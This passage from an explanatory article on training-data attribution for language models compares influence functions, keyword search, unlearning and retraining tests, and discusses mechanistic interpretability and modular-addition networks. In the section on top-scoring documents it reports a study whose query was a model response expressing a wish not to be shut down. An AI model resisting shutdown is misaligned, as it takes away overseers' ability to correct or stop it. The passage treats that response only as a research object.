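so 75 per cent accuracy means a correlation of about $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. High accuracy together with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two methods agree in some cases and rank documents in nearly the reverse order in others. Anyone using gradient similarity as a cheap substitute for influence would then need to know which case they were in.

Two gradient methods can agree because they share the same errors, so agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. But the low agreement between families matters when a search uses a method that needs little compute to shortlist documents for one that needs more. When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the results, they found that word-overlap methods often matched documents because of repeated prompt templates, while gradient methods tended to group examples whose responses had a similar structure. A keyword filter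 may therefore remove many of the documents that a gradient method would rank highest.

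## What the highest-scoring documents contain

Retraining the largest models takes too much compute, so researchers usually read the highest-ranked documents and judge whether they make sense. Grosse and colleagues first did this at scale in 2023, with models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a response expressing a wish not to be shut down. Anthropic reports that the top passages for the smallest model shared strings of words with the response, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant, while those for the largest model were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. For an arithmetic word problem, the smallest model's top passage shared only the word "clip" with the query, while the largest model's explained how to solve a similar problem.

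Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and rescored the ten English passages that had ranked highest for the original query. The passages' influence on the translations grew considerably with model size. This is better evidence of abstraction than a shared theme is, because an English passage and a Korean query have hardly any words in common.

However, Grosse and colleagues found that the abstraction is surprisingly limited, because influence falls almost to zero when the key phrases appear in reverse order. A passage that names George Washington before calling him the first president would have little influence on the completion "The first President of the United States was George Washington", although a human reader would learn the same fact from it.

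A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but it was still spread over many passages. No single passage had nearly enough influence to account for a typical sentence of output, which is evidence against the models reciting training text. Averaged over many queries, influence was divided about evenly between the layers, but for single queries it was often concentrated in a few.

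### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters to compare factual questions with questions that require calculation. The most influential documents for a calculation rarely contained the answer, but often showed how to solve that type of problem, with a formula or code. A document also tended to have similar influence on different calculations of the same type, whereas the influential documents were mostly different for each factual question.

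This suggests that the models learn procedures from worked examples and apply them to new numbers. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. If the ranking often misses text that states a fact, the absence of an answer from the top of the list is weaker evidence that the model didn't learn from text containing it.

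In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between stating a fact and influencing the model's answer. They searched a corpus of 160 billion tokens for text that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to factual questions. BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, was better than their method, TrackStar, at finding passages that state the fact. But training the model for one more step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than training on BM25's did. Some of TrackStar's passages only made a name more familiar or a type of answer more likely.

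In an earlier, more controlled test in 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not know, so they knew exactly which examples had taught it each fact. Sindlinger and colleagues report that BM25 did best here too, finding those examples more reliably than TracIn or a search based on text embeddings.

### Pooling scores by topic and format

If many documents each contribute slightly to a skill, the highest-scoring ones may reveal little about where it came from. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, therefore average the scores over whole regions of the corpus. They studied OLMo3-7B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. Classifiers sorted web pages and scanned documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 bins such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from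 each bin, 5.7 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. A bin's score for a benchmark is the simple average over all pairs of a sampled document from the bin and a benchmark question. The researchers then standardised the 576 bin scores for each benchmark.

Averaging reduces noise. Suppose scores within each bin have a standard deviation of 1 and the means of two bins differ by 0.05. A random document from the bin with the higher mean will outscore one from the other bin only 51 per cent of the time, but with 10,000 documents from each, the difference between the averages is 3.5 times its standard error.

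Matlin and colleagues used four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, and two parts of a larger test, MMLU, cover knowledge of the social sciences and of STEM. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. The most supportive format was customer support for SocialIQA and documentation for the other three. Literature was a supportive topic for SocialIQA but among the most negative for the rest.

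The most supportive bin for SocialIQA was customer support about literature, at 16.0 standard deviations above the mean. The same bin scored −7.3 for social-science knowledge and −5.8 for STEM knowledge. Matlin and colleagues suggest that social reasoning depends more on complex literary and narrative content, but customer-support pages are odd evidence for that, and creative writing scored close to zero. SocialIQA asks about short stories involving people, while the other benchmarks are closer to school exams, so the scores may partly reflect the style of the questions rather than the skill needed to answer them.

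Pooling also has drawbacks. An average hides which documents in a bin matter, and it cannot remove an error that affects the whole bin in the same direction, such as a bias towards short texts. It also ignores how common each kind of document is. A bin of 20,000 documents with an average score of 3 ranks above a bin of 20 million with an average of 1, although the larger bin's total score is over 300 times as high. Even that total would not estimate the effect of removing the bin, because TrackStar normalises the gradients. The classifiers also did not cover the corpus's collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, so the map for STEM lacks some of the most obviously relevant text.

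The document gradients came from the base model, but the question gradients came from its instruction-tuned version, which follows the benchmarks' format more reliably. Combining them assumes that instruction tuning would leave any change to the base model unaltered.

### Checking the scores by unlearning

Matlin and colleagues checked their scores with machine unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it gets worse at chosen text but keeps its other abilities. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) had proposed unlearning itself as an attribution method. The method is to unlearn each training dataset in turn and measure how the model's performance changes. Another version takes less compute but is more sensitive to settings such as the batch size. It is to unlearn the test data instead and measure the effect on each training dataset.

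For each of the 24 topics, Matlin and colleagues unlearned either the highest-scoring documents or random ones from the same topic, then compared the losses in accuracy. Unlearning the high-scoring documents reduced accuracy clearly more on SocialIQA. The difference was weak for STEM knowledge and not significant for social-science knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents typically reduced accuracy slightly more. Because both sets came from the same topic, the comparison tests the ranking of documents within topics and does not directly test the map of 576 bins.

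Even the positive result on SocialIQA follows partly from how the score is defined. To first order, a small unlearning step on a document changes the loss on a question by the learning rate times the dot product of their gradients. Apart from TrackStar's normalisation and curvature correction, this is the attribution score. Unlearning high-scoring documents should therefore lower benchmark performance if the scores describe the finished model's sensitivities at all, whether or not the model acquired the skill from those documents. This makes the failures on the other benchmarks more informative than the success on SocialIQA.

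Unlearning may also hide a capability without removing it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that an unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without the data. If harmless fine-tuning brings the behaviour back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, unlearning did not fully remove the data's influence.

### Corpora with known relevant text

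A reader who finds a plausible document at the top of a list cannot tell which other documents should be there. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by choosing properties they could filter out of the training data. For each property, they trained one GPT-2-type model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences are the likely source of those answers.

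They studied four points of English grammar, using minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one respect that makes one of them ungrammatical:

- A reflexive has to match its subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself").
- Negative polarity items such as "anymore" normally need a negation or a question ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore").
- Some quantifiers cannot follow "there are" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars").
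- A question word cannot leave its noun behind ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). This is a wh-island effect.

Another experiment tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A model had to rank the right answer first among 5 to 60 candidates, in three phrasings. Removing a fact meant deleting every sentence that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common.

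To find the sentences responsible for a correct answer, they used an influence contrast,

$$\Delta\mathcal I(z) = \mathcal I(z,s^+) - \mathcal I(z,s^-),$$

where $s^+$ is the correct sentence, $s^-$ the incorrect one, and a positive $\mathcal I$ means that training on $z$ supports the sentence. Influence on the words that the two sentences share should largely cancel. They then measured precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the property.

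The table gives results for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Accuracy and precision are percentages. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 for grammar and almost 0 for facts. The fourth and fifth columns count the items that only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Full model | Filtered model | Only full model right | Only filtered model right | Best precision in top ten |
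|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 | 86 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 | 51 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 | 50 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 | 30 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 | 35 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 | 26 |

K-FAC had the best precision for all four points of grammar and TrackStar had the best for facts, while plain gradient similarity was generally the weakest method. Even the lower figures are far above chance. If a hundred of the five million sentences searched mention both entities in a fact, a random selection would have a precision of 0.002 per cent, so a precision of 26 per cent is about 13,000 times as high.

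Some of the failures may be due to the test. The filtered model did better than the full one on 158 of the Wikipedia facts, so many of the 261 differences in the other direction may also be unrelated to the missing sentences. The two models saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that deleting text about Warsaw can make a model less likely to answer "Warsaw" incorrectly when asked about other capitals. Precision was generally higher for properties with few facts on which the filtered model did better, which would make sense if the low figures partly reflect facts that the model had not learned from the filtered sentences.

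In a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences for each of two phenomena, the filters found only 78 per cent of the relevant quantifier sentences and 62 per cent of the relevant wh-island sentences. If the search retrieved a relevant sentence that the filters had missed, that result counted as an error.

BM25, a keyword search, found reflexives perfectly. This was easy because "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ in the pair, and the researchers had defined the relevant sentences by the presence of such words. BM25 matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse in the other cases. For facts, the contrast left only the answer's name to search for, so BM25 scored sentences that mention only the answer about the same as sentences that mention both entities.

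Without the incorrect sentence for comparison, the influence methods did about as well on quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but much worse on reflexives and negative polarity items. Someone explaining an ordinary model output may not know which alternative to compare it with.

### Sentences that help without containing the property

Many of the retrieved sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a useful sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee", in which a pronoun also agrees with the subject. For polarity items, the retrieved sentences included some with a negation but no polarity item. Sentences that did contain the property usually had the same reflexive or polarity item as the query. In the largest model, this was true of 96 per cent of the relevant sentences for reflexives and 79 per cent for polarity items, so the scores seem to depend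 on particular words at least as much as on the general rule.

Results for facts were less encouraging. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent of the top-ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. Others stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of Germany when the question was about the capital of France. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments' high scores on normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

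Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested by retraining whether such related sentences really help. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, each from a different starting point, and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. Their observable was a smooth version of the model's preference within a minimal pair,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(x^+) - \log p_\theta(x^-)\big),$$

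where $x^+$ is the grammatical sentence, $x^-$ the ungrammatical one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss has its largest gradients for pairs on which the model is wrong or unsure, so the scores concentrate on weak preferences. For each phenomenon, they averaged the loss over 307 to 462 pairs and scored every training sentence with EK-FAC.

They then set aside the direct evidence, the sentences that a hand-written filter identified as containing the phenomenon. The table shows the percentage of direct evidence at different depths of the ranking for some of the phenomena.

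| Phenomenon | Top 100 | Top 60,000 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 90.0 | 14.9 | 1.17 |
| Verb agreement across an intervening noun | 71.0 | 34.1 | 18.30 |
| Passives | 29.4 | 12.7 | 4.30 |
| Choice of "him" or "himself" in embedded clauses | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Quantifiers after "there" were again the easiest to find, which agrees with the results of Sindlinger and colleagues. Direct evidence was more common near the top for nearly every phenomenon, but for most it was still a minority of the top 100. This is partly because such evidence is rare in the corpus. For example, only a few hundred sentences had a reflexive after a relative clause of the right kind.

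The researchers removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that were not direct evidence, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained each model from its original starting point with the remaining data in the same order. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies. On minal pairs not used in the scoring, removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

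The sentences were also specific to their phenomenon. Removing them lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on the others. Removing the top 60,000 sentences from a BM25 search lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary does not explain the effect. More often, the sentences shared the phenomenon's structure. In the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, they met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

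Deletion worked much better here than in the fine-tuning experiments of Luo and colleagues or Rosser and Lee. These models started from random parameters, so no earlier training could make up for the deleted data, and the deletions covered tens of thousands of sentences chosen for one narrow skill.

The result has some weaknesses. The largest losses were mostly in phenomena the models had barely learned, and across the 15 phenomena, accuracy before the removal had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the size of the additional loss. For one type of question, the models began at 31 per cent accuracy, below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The test pairs also came from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring, so some of the loss may reflect weaker performance on those templates rather than weaker grammar. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the poorly learned phenomena.

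Some of the sentences labelled "indirect" are also arguably direct evidence. One filter for agreement between determiners and nouns covers only the nouns in the test set, so a sentence containing "those products" counted as indirect evidence for "this sketch", although the construction is identical. The researchers did not check by hand how many direct examples the filters missed.

For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence for the comparison, Dai and colleagues found that removing the indirect evidence did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence. This does not show that indirect evidence generally matters more, because they chose the indirect sentences for their high scores and the direct ones at random. For the most common of the five phenomena, removing 60,000 direct sentences also left 87 per cent of the direct evidence in place.

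### Error or indirect learning

A retrieved document without the target property may be a mistake by the method, or it may have helped the model in an unexpected way. For grammar, the retraining results suggest that the model learned indirectly from such documents. Removing the retrieved sentences damages the model's handling of one grammatical phenomenon and hardly affects the others, which would not happen if those sentences were random errors. However, the retraining removed groups of 60,000 sentences, which could include many irrelevant ones, so the results are weak evidence about any single sentence near the top of a list.

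For facts, there are signs of both. The fragments promoted by normalisation look like errors. But the model trained on filtered Wikipedia still gave the right answer for 398 of the 659 supported facts that the full model had learned, even though the filter had removed nearly all the sentences linking the two entities. Some such sentences may have escaped the filter because they used other names for the entities, but the model could also have used related facts or a general preference for certain answers. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier retraining work in which removing the sentences that mention both entities only partly prevented models from learning a fact.

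A sentence about France that never mentions Paris can influence the answer "Paris is in France", because it makes the word "France" more likely in general. The score is then correct for the observable, but the observable measures more than knowledge of the fact. Such sentences can fill the top of a list because they are so common. Suppose that for every sentence mentioning both entities, 1,000 mention only one, and that every sentence of the first kind scores above some threshold, but only one in 200 of the second kind does. Above the threshold, sentences mentioning one entity will outnumber those mentioning both by five to one. Precision will be 17 per cent, even though the scores separate the two kinds of sentence very well. One remedy is a more specific observable, such as the influence contrast or a concept inside the model.

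Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain the model without the sentences they retrieved, so it is unclear how many of the single mentions helped it learn the facts. One could test this by removing only the high-scoring single mentions, retraining, and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random sentences that mention the same entities.

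## What an attribution must show to establish a mechanism

Scoring documents by their effect on an internal component is more specific than scoring them by their effect on a sentence, but the scores alone don't establish a mechanism. Suppose that repetitive web pages have high scores for an induction head, and that the model is good at copying. To show that the pages taught the model to copy by causing the head to form, we would need to establish four claims, each with its own experiment.

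| Claim | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|
| The data affected the behaviour | Retrain without the data and measure the behaviour |
| The data affected the component | Retrain without the data and measure the component, for example by a head's induction score |
| The component produces the behaviour | Switch the component off in the trained model and measure the behaviour |
| The data affected the behaviour through the component | Train with and without the data, swap the component's output between the two models, and measure the behaviour |

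Influence scores estimate the results of the two retraining experiments. They are not evidence that the component produces the behaviour, and testing whether it does requires intervening on the network itself.

Training data can affect both a behaviour and the component that produces it without acting through that component. Suppose a behaviour has strength $b = d \cdot \min(c, 1)$, where $c$ is the strength of the component and $d$ is the strength of another part of the network. Training with the data gives $c = 3$ and $d = 2$, and training without it gives $c = 2$ and $d = 1$. Removing the data therefore weakens the component and halves the behaviour from 2 to 1, and switching the component off eliminates the behaviour. But putting the weaker component into the model trained with the data leaves the behaviour at 2, so the data acted entirely through the other part.

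The swap works because it splits the total effect in two. Let $b(s, c)$ be the behaviour of the model trained with the data ($s = 1$) or without it ($s = 0$), using the component's output from the run with the data ($c = 1$) or without it ($c = 0$). Then

$$b(1,1) - b(0,0) = \big[b(1,1) - b(1,0)\big] + \big[b(1,0) - b(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect through the component, and the second is the effect that bypasses it.

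One could also estimate the effect through the component without retraining, by multiplying the component's effect on the behaviour, $\partial b/\partial c$, by the data's influence on the component. In the example, $\partial b/\partial c$ is zero because $c$ is above 1, so the estimate is correctly zero. But the estimate would also be zero if the data had raised $c$ from 0 to 3, which would be wrong because the behaviour would not occur without the data.

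Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, split the effect of a training example in a related way. They fitted a linear regression that predicts how strongly a Llama model with 3 billion parameters tends to refuse a prompt from the activity of 75 sparse autoencoder features. They then took one training step on an example and estimated how much the regression's coefficients would change because of the change in the features' activity, and how much because of the change in the tendency to refuse. However, the change in refusal includes any change that came through the features, so this does not separate effects through the features from effects that bypass them. The regression is also a rough substitute for the model. It classified 64 to 70 per cent of held-out prompts correctly, between 1.6 and 13.9 percentage points better than always guessing the more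 common answer.

### Two networks with the same scores

A score for the whole network cannot identify what its individual units encode. This is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network, which computes hidden activations $h = W_1x$ and outputs $W_2h$. Take any rotation matrix $R$ and change the initial weights to

$$W_1' = RW_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2R^\top.$$

The output is the same, because $R^\top R$ is the identity, but each hidden unit now computes a mixture of what the original units computed.

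Training does not undo this. If $e$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the gradients are

$$\nabla_{W_1}L = W_2^\top e\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_{W_2}L = e\,h^\top,$$

and in the second network they become $R\,\nabla_{W_1}L$ and $(\nabla_{W_2}L)R^\top$. A step of plain gradient descent therefore takes the rotated weights to a rotated copy of the original network's new weights. The same holds for every later step, so the two networks compute the same function throughout training.

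The dot product of the gradients of a query $q$ and a training example $z$ is

$$(x_q^\top x_z)\,(W_2^\top e_q)^\top(W_2^\top e_z) + (e_q^\top e_z)\,(h_q^\top h_z).$$

Rotating the hidden layer preserves every dot product in this formula, so gradient similarity and TracIn scores are identical in the two networks. Damped influence scores are also identical, because the Hessian rotates with the parameters. Even retraining without $z$ would not distinguish the networks, since it changes both networks' outputs in the same way.

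For example, let $W_1$ be the identity matrix and $W_2 = (1, 1)$, and rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees. The training example has input $(1, 0)$ and target 2. The loss is half the squared error, and the observable is the output for the same input. The scores in the table are the estimated rise in that output per unit of learning rate.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 computes | $x_1$ | $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
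| Unit 2 computes | $x_2$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Outgoing weights | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Fall in output if unit 1 is off | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output if unit 2 is off | 0 | 1 |
| Score, whole network | 3 | 3 |
| Score, unit 1's weights only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Score, unit 2's weights only | 1 | 2.5 |

The output for this input depends entirely on unit 1 in one network and entirely on unit 2 in the other, yet the whole-network score is 3 in both. The swap experiment can also mislead here. Replacing unit 2's activation in the rotated network with unit 2's activation from the original lowers the output from 1 to 0, although the two networks compute the same function. Swapping components therefore makes sense only if they use the same code in both models. Starting both runs from the same checkpoint makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

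Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that any invertible matrix $Q$ can replace the rotation in such networks, with $W_1' = QW_1$ and $W_2' = W_2Q^{-1}$, without changing the outputs. In one case they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still solved its task. If the weights also have the smallest possible total norm, the similarities between the items' activations are fixed, but the hidden layer can still be rotated or reflected, which changes what single units encode. Transformations that stretch the hidden layer do change the scores. In the original network above, doubling $W_1$ and halving $W_2$ leaves every output unchanged but raises the score from 3 to 4.5.

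Scores for one unit's weights do distinguish the original network from the rotated one. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses this kind of restriction to score a component with weights $\theta_c$:

$$\mathcal{I}_f^{(c)}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_c} f^\top\, H_c^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c} L(z,\theta),$$

where $H_c$ is the curvature within those weights alone. This estimates how $f$ would respond if only the component's own weights could move. It still does not show what the component contributes now. In the rotated network, unit 1 has a score of 0.5 although its outgoing weight is zero, because a training step would give it a role it does not yet have.

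The argument does not apply to every kind of component. If each hidden unit applies its own non-linear function, as in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, rotating the units generally changes the output. In the form of attention given earlier, rotating a head's query and key vectors together changes what each coordinate encodes but not the head's attention pattern, which depends only on their dot products. The problem therefore concerns the coordinates within a head, not the head as a whole.

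### Why Adam breaks the symmetry

Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient separately to rescale its updates. Squaring the coordinates and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam therefore treats rotated copies of a network differently, unless the rotation only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs.

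In the example above, with a learning rate of 0.1, a step of plain gradient descent raises the output from 1 to 1.31 in both networks. Adam's first step moves every weight that has a non-zero gradient by about 0.1, whatever the size of the gradient. This raises the original network's output to 1.31 and the rotated network's to 1.29, so the two no longer compute the same function.

Singh found the same divergence in transformers that initially computed identical functions but whose query and key weights differed by a rotation. Under Adam, the models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. They did not diverge under a version of Adam that used one step size for all the weights.

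The choice of coordinates therefore affects what a network trained with Adam learns, but whole-network scores are still not informative about units. Rotating the linear network's hidden layer after training changes the units but not the function or the dot products of the final gradients, whichever optimiser was used.

### Upstream effects, timing and shared data

An attribution score restricted to a component's own weights leaves out effects that reach the component through earlier ones. Suppose the induction score is $uv$, where $u$ is the strength of a previous-token head in an earlier layer and $v$ is the strength of the induction head that relies on it. A document that raises $u$ from 1 to 1.2 and leaves $v$ unchanged raises the induction score by 20 per cent, but its attribution score restricted to the induction head's weights is zero.

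*Mechanistic Data Attribution* acknowledges this omission and argues that adding up influence along the whole path would mix documents that train the earlier head with documents that train the induction head. That is a fair reason to keep the two contributions separate, but reporting both would still help, because a low score that leaves out the upstream part is weak evidence that a document did not affect the component.

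Data can also change when a component forms without changing whether it forms. Suppose a head's induction score jumps from 0 to 0.8 at step 1,000, and removing its top-scoring documents delays the jump to step 1,500. Comparing the two runs at step 1,200 would suggest that the head depends entirely on those documents, while comparing them at step 2,000 would suggest that the documents had no effect. The induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* behaved similarly, and ended up with similar scores whether the researchers had removed or repeated influential documents. An experiment that stops soon after the component usually forms supports only a claim about timing. To show that the component needed certain data, researchers must train long enough to see whether it forms late without them.

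A mechanism is also harder to establish when another one learns from the same data. A page full of repeated phrases might strengthen both an induction head and another head that detects what the examples in a prompt have in common. Removing such pages would weaken both heads, so the induction score would fall along with any behaviour that depends only on the other head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* treats such joint changes as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning (the use of earlier text in a prompt to improve later predictions), but concedes that "latent confounders remain a possibility".

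Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this link by changing what the model learned from its data. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could predict by copying, which was 31.7 per cent of the tokens. That model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on this accuracy over the first 5,000 steps, so it mattered which tokens were excluded, and not just how many.

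The model could still learn tasks whose answers it could not simply copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Its accuracy averaged 19.5 per cent over 34 such tasks, against 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Strong induction heads are therefore not necessary for this kind of learning, although the weaker ones that remained may have helped. The main results come from one random seed per model.

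The experiment also casts doubt on the usual measure of in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. The altered model seemed to get worse by this measure during training, even as it learned the tasks. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the measure mostly reflects copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used a measure of the same kind, so its results could mean only that data which strengthens induction heads makes a model better at copying.

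Removing data can also change what a model learns from the rest. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting some personal information from the training data made the model memorise more of what remained. A change after retraining is therefore not always due to the loss of the deleted content.

### Whether attribution counts as mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the network's internals and to intervene on them to support causal claims. They write that attribution to training data meets neither requirement and that researchers generally do not count it as mechanistic, because it attributes behaviour to the data while "completely ignoring internal computations".

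That wording is too strong for gradient-based methods, since the gradients depend on every layer's activations. But the rotated network still supports the underlying argument, because two networks can have the same whole-network scores for every query and training example while different units perform the computation. Those scores therefore cannot be evidence for one account of the units over another.

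Anthropic presented the influence functions of Grosse and colleagues as a complement to mechanistic work. Circuit research starts from small components and works up, attribution starts from a behaviour and works down, and the two "should meet in the middle". The best reason to start from a behaviour is that researchers can study role-playing or reasoning in a large model before anyone can describe the circuits involved. Anthropic suggested that breaking influence down by layer and token could help to find the neurons and circuits responsible.

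Habibi and colleagues give a different reason, which is that understanding a model's internal structure does not show which data produced it. An exact description of a circuit would explain how a model refuses a request, but not which training examples to change so that the next model refuses differently.

Barez and colleagues accept much of this and include attribution in their survey. They describe a growing practice in which researchers use mechanistic analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it against the training data. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what attribution can establish alone. Scores for an attention head or a feature do provide information about the network's internals, but retraining on different data intervenes on the data, not on the computation. Barez and colleagues say that a probe can become mechanistic once researchers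 use the direction it found to intervene on the model. By the same standard, attribution to a component could become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers also switched off or swapped that component and measured the behaviour.

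## Tests in small models with known mechanisms

Researchers rarely know in advance how a component of a large model works, so they have nothing to check its attribution scores against. In a few small networks, they have worked out the algorithm by studying the weights and activations, so their account of the mechanism does not depend on attribution. It is also practical to save a small network at every training step and to retrain it with parts exchanged.

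### Modular addition and grokking

A much-studied example is a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$, meaning that it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by $p$. With $p = 113$, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. The network receives each number as a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out that such a network turns addition into rotation around a circle, according to *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023). The network represents a number $a$ by $\cos\omega a$ and $\sin\omega a$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the two inputs using identities such as

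$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a sum of $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ over several values of $k$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With only $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so the network would have to rely on a tiny difference. With $k = 5$, 20 and 47 together, the right answer scores 3 and its neighbours 0.54. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports similar behaviour in networks that add more than two numbers.

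Networks trained on this task often show grokking. They first memorise the training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues divided this process into three stages: the network memorises the data, it forms a circuit for the general method, and weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two competing circuits, one that memorises and one that uses the trigonometric method.

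### ExPLAIND

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extended the exact path kernel, which splits a network's output among training examples and steps, from plain gradient descent to AdamW. For $N$ steps, and for each weight $j$,

$$f(x,\theta_N) = f(x,\theta_0) - \sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\sum_j g_{s,j}(x)\Big[\sum_k u_{s,j}(x_k) + \eta_s\lambda\,\theta_{s,j}\Big].$$

Here $g_{s,j}(x)$ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight $j$, averaged along the straight line from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$. The term $u_{s,j}(x_k)$ is how far training example $x_k$ pushed that weight at step $s$, and the last term is the pull of weight decay, with strength $\lambda$. The push includes gradients from earlier steps, through AdamW's momentum:

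$$u_{s,j}(x_k) = \eta_s\sum_{i\le s}\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,s-i}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s+1}}\;\frac{w_{i,k}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{s+1,j}}+\epsilon}\;\frac{\partial L(x_k,\theta_i)}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the example's weight in batch $i$, or zero if the example is not in the batch, and $\hat v_{s+1,j}$ is AdamW's running average of squared gradients. In the modular-addition network $\beta_1$ was 0.98, so after the first steps only 2 per cent of a gradient's contribution to the weight updates came at its own step, and about half came within 35 steps.

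Each product $g_{s,j}(x)\,u_{s,j}(x_k)$ is a score for one weight, one step and one training example. A positive score means that the push lowered the output. Researchers can sum the scores in different ways, for instance over all examples and all the weights in a layer to follow that layer's contribution through training. They usually have to sum them because the full set for a single prediction of the modular-addition network would contain more than 80 trillion numbers. The same derivation works for the loss or for an activation inside the network.

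The scores cover only the change since initialisation, so a weight that starts at a useful value and never moves scores zero, even if removing it would ruin the prediction. They also omit an example's effect on AdamW's step sizes, because the derivation takes $\hat v$ as given.

### How accurate the scores are

Eichin and colleagues first checked whether the scores add up to the network's output. The average derivative along each step has to be computed numerically. With 10 points per step, the sum matched the modular-addition network's answer only 74.8 per cent of the time. With 100 points, it always matched, as it did for two image classifiers.

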